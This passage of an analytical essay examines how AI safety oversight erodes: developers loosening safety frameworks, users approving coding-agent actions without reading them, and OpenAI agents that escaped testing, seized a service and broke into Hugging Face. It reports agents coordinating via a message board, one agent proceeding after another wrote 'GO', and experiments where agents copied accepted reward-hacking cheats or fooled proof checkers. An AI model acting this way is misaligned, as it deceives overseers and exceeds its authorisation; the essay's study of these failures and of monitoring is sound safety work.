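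These changes would fill a gap and would also bind OpenAI's competitors. They would give regulators a count of near misses, but each developer could still loosen its own thresholds.

California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not mention SB 53 in its title and invokes older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

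If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and OpenAI could not amend that order the way it amends its framework. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) seek orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm, too late to prevent the small steps that led to it.

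### Limits that a developer cannot rewrite

A company may be unable to rewrite a promise alone if it made that promise in an agreement with someone else. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's Attorney General obtained concessions from the company, including that it would prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). However, a company can much more easily argue that it has met a duty to "prioritise safety" than a duty to run a particular test before a release.

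In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough power, arrange independent assessments and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement.

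Signing together can make each company a little less afraid that its rivals will relax their safety standards while it holds back. Outside assessors may also notice breaches that the companies would miss or hide. But the agreement sets no common threshold, and a company that abandons it risks only its reputation and the President's displeasure. The agreement therefore does little to prevent breaches or gradual rewriting.

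Congress could set firmer limits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals pending in early December, none of which is law. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, so a developer could no longer get a model through by editing its own threshold. They differ in what else they would fix:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend on how officials used the power to block models.
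- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval before release would do little about models that developers use internally, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the companies could assess those models. A limit on how fast capabilities grow, like the limit on the growth of risk that Krueger mentions, would give people more time to notice danger without capping how capable models eventually become.

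Any of these bills would also weaken the excuse that rivals are less careful, at least when those rivals are subject to American law. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's pause commitment failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. That explains much of the failure, but Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds, and a law would not make the tests clearer.

### Writing rules for a changing technology

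The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little. He believes AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should take the lead. Anthropic's experience gives his view some support, because a law that made the company's 2023 policy permanent would have required a safety margin that nobody could reliably measure.

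Parts of SB 53 itself have become outdated. The law identifies the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them, which can become a poor guide as methods improve. The legislature expected this and told a state department to review that definition every year. But the yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical incident, and that definition failed in July.

Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but thinks the companies shouldn't either. In American accounting, an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies could revise a test much faster than a legislature could. However,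 if developers could choose which body supervised them, they might choose the most lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw the licences of lax bodies. Independent auditors alone would not be enough, because a company can pass an audit against a framework that requires almost nothing.

A law can also leave the technical content of safety frameworks to developers and regulate how they change it. Suppose developers could tighten their frameworks immediately but had to announce any loosening 90 days before it took effect. The threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic removed in February 2026 would have stayed in force until late May. Anthropic could still have changed a rule that no longer made sense, but it would first have had to apply the rule to Claude Opus 4.6, which had proved hard to assess.

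An outside reviewer should decide which changes count as loosening, because a developer would naturally call a mixed change a tightening. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, for example, loosened one part of a weapons threshold and tightened another, and whether the result was stricter overall depends on which models and weapons turn out to matter. The delay could apply to any change that the reviewer could not confidently call stricter, unless the reviewer approved an emergency exception.

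## Loosening oversight of AI systems in daily use

Laws about revising safety frameworks don't apply to a programmer who stops reading her coding agent's permission requests, because she hasn't changed any framework. The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks this kind of drift is already common. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable, although the models don't consistently follow instructions. Usually nothing bad happens, so people become less careful or stop checking because "it worked last time". Rehberger calls this the normalization of deviance, a term he borrows from Vaughan. He thinks the danger is greatest with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Willison wonders whether anyone will care until such an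 attack does serious economic harm.

Feynman criticised the same reasoning at NASA. An agent's record can be much longer than the shuttle's 24 flights, which makes it better evidence. If an agent has taken 3,000 actions without doing harm, its user can be 95% confident that no more than about one action in 1,000 is harmful. But an agent that takes 100 actions a day could still do harm about once every ten days.

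The calculation also assumes that future actions will be like past ones, and an attacker can make sure they aren't. Unlike cold weather acting on an O-ring, someone who plants instructions for an agent will choose the ones most likely to work. We can therefore learn very little from ten thousand actions without an attack about how the agent would behave during one.

Other differences favour the users. The shuttle's O-rings did not improve between flights, but AI models do, so a permission that was reckless to give last year's model may be reasonable to give this year's. Many of an agent's mistakes are also small and reversible, which gives people a chance to learn from them before a disaster.

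NASA also kept detailed records, while most people who use AI agents write nothing down. Even developers don't track problems consistently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

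A post on Bubbles recounts a comparison by Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, that fits everyday use of AI better than the NASA example does. A nurse on her first day in an emergency room responds fully to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms she takes them less seriously. She gradually stops looking, whereas NASA's engineers kept examining the damage but changed their minds about what it meant.

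### Permissions that grow with experience

Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, which by default asked them to approve each action. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The study, part of which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust builds steadily, but also that some users may just be adjusting the default to suit themselves.

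These figures don't prove that individual users became more permissive, because people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

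Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user.) These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. People often supervise competent colleagues this way. It works if mistakes take time to do harm or are easy to undo, but it wouldn't stop a single command that deletes a database.

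Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical one stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, from which Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more freedom than people gave them. But growing carelessness among users would also produce a smooth rise. To distinguish earned trust from carelessness, researchers would need to know how often the agent made serious mistakes at each level of freedom, and whether users considered those error rates when they changed their settings.

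### People who approve almost everything

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem *approval fatigue*.

A 97% approval rate would be fine if nearly all the requests were harmless, as they probably are. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each coding session, the test software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would do nothing if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

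The decline looks like fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who click without reading may also get through the most requests. The early figure is more worrying. Even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so most of the protection that the requests seemed to offer was missing before anyone had time to drift. (People might be more careful with their own code than with a test project.)

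Many users have turned off some or all of Claude Code's permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading a request takes five seconds. A user who reads every request spends about 14 hours for each dangerous command she finds. That time is well spent if the command would destroy a month's work, but reading any one request brings her almost no noticeable benefit. Her position is much like that of the man whose dial adds a tiny chance of death.

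In August Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers so that an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 137 of the 143 that the testers caught. If it does equally well in the example, the user would have to read for about 126 hours to find one dangerous command that it missed, so she may be right to stop reading.

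The new default provides looser oversight than having a person read every request carefully, but tighter oversight than most people were providing. It also sets aside the broadest rules that users had written to avoid the requests. Anthropic compares it with an average user clicking through prompts, a baseline that has already dropped from careful review. But few people seem ever to have read requests that carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

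Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose the automated check may give their agents different work.

People could also cancel out the improvement by delegating more, as Rasmussen would expect. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%, so the same number would get through if agents took about eight times as many actions. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase.

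All of these figures come from the company that sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* provides a small outside measurement. Of 230 changes that agents wrote and project owners accepted in May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The data cover only one short period, so they can't show whether review is declining, and some people may have checked the code elsewhere.

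### Weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

AI developers also have to supervise their own agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

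OpenAI did have monitors, automated systems that read a model's written reasoning and look for misconduct. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason not to block a model during a test, but it doesn't justify leaving the model unmonitored.

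OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe a series of earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
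| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared software service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and fixed the known weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
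| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | Began stopping the tests, then informed Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response.

The table shows little sign of normalisation, although work resumed after each surprise, as it did in the list of O-ring flights. Different people saw different warnings, and the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. This looks more like the loss of information between levels that Vaughan found at NASA. Only the decision on 27 June looks like someone judging a known departure to be tolerable.

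OpenAI's account also contains no evidence that the company had gradually cut back its monitoring, which had never covered these tests. On the public evidence, OpenAI misjudged one model and failed to correct the mistake during about six weeks of warnings. Its safety margin may still have shrunk gradually, even if the company relaxed no safeguards, because the models became more capable while tests like this one remained unmonitored.

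The models themselves also changed gradually. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were unavailable or didn't work. Some received rewards after doing so, which can make a model more likely to do it again.

The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* suggests another explanation. In the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, a normal accident results from unexpected interactions in a complex system and can happen without any decline in standards. The agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, which fits the theory. But staff had seen agents get around their restrictions weeks earlier, so the breach was not entirely unexpected.

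The independent investigation does little to settle the question. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If OpenAI lost control of its agents as often as California alleges, staff may have had many more chances to get used to it.

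### Monitoring at a fifth of the computing cost

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For Astra, this covers all use with tools. Simple detectors check every *token* (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Staff let the 27 June test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue.

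OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since the company had already used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though this varies widely. A safeguard like this is especially vulnerable to drift, because its cost appears in every budget and a month without a real alert can make it look unnecessary. Managers should be willing to replace it with a cheaper monitor that catches as many deliberately planted violations. But managers who propose monitoring only half the work because most alerts are false are reasoning like Brandwine's nurse.

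Axios reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the breach. This could help the measures last, because a requirement that depends on a model's capability still applies after people have forgotten the incident that led to it.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

During the breach, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents follow one another's example in this way.

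Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. In some conditions, an agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, with labels showing which ones the system had accepted. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below come from several experiments with that model.

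| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Permission matters, because agents shown the same code cheated less when a note reversed the acceptance. Permission can even be enough without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. But a third of agents also cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected, so knowing a working method probably matters too.

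At NASA, accepting one deviation likewise set a precedent for the next. But Vaid's agents broke a clear rule in a single step, and the experiments did not test whether they would go on to worse violations. The experiments are therefore evidence that accepted deviations spread, but not that standards slip gradually.

The habit partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A company could therefore start each task with a fresh agent, but this would help only if it also kept accepted cheats out of the files the new agent reads.

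In larger networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and left out the labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned its teammates, 20% of them cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked as accepted. The Thiokol engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* faced a similar difficulty, because NASA had already accepted damage to the O-rings.

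Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which an agent working on mathematical proofs discovered for itself how to fool the program that checked them. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

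It is less clear how much the agents in the Hugging Face incident corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents that read the board refused to take part.

Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record might work better than labelling it, but Vaid did not test this.
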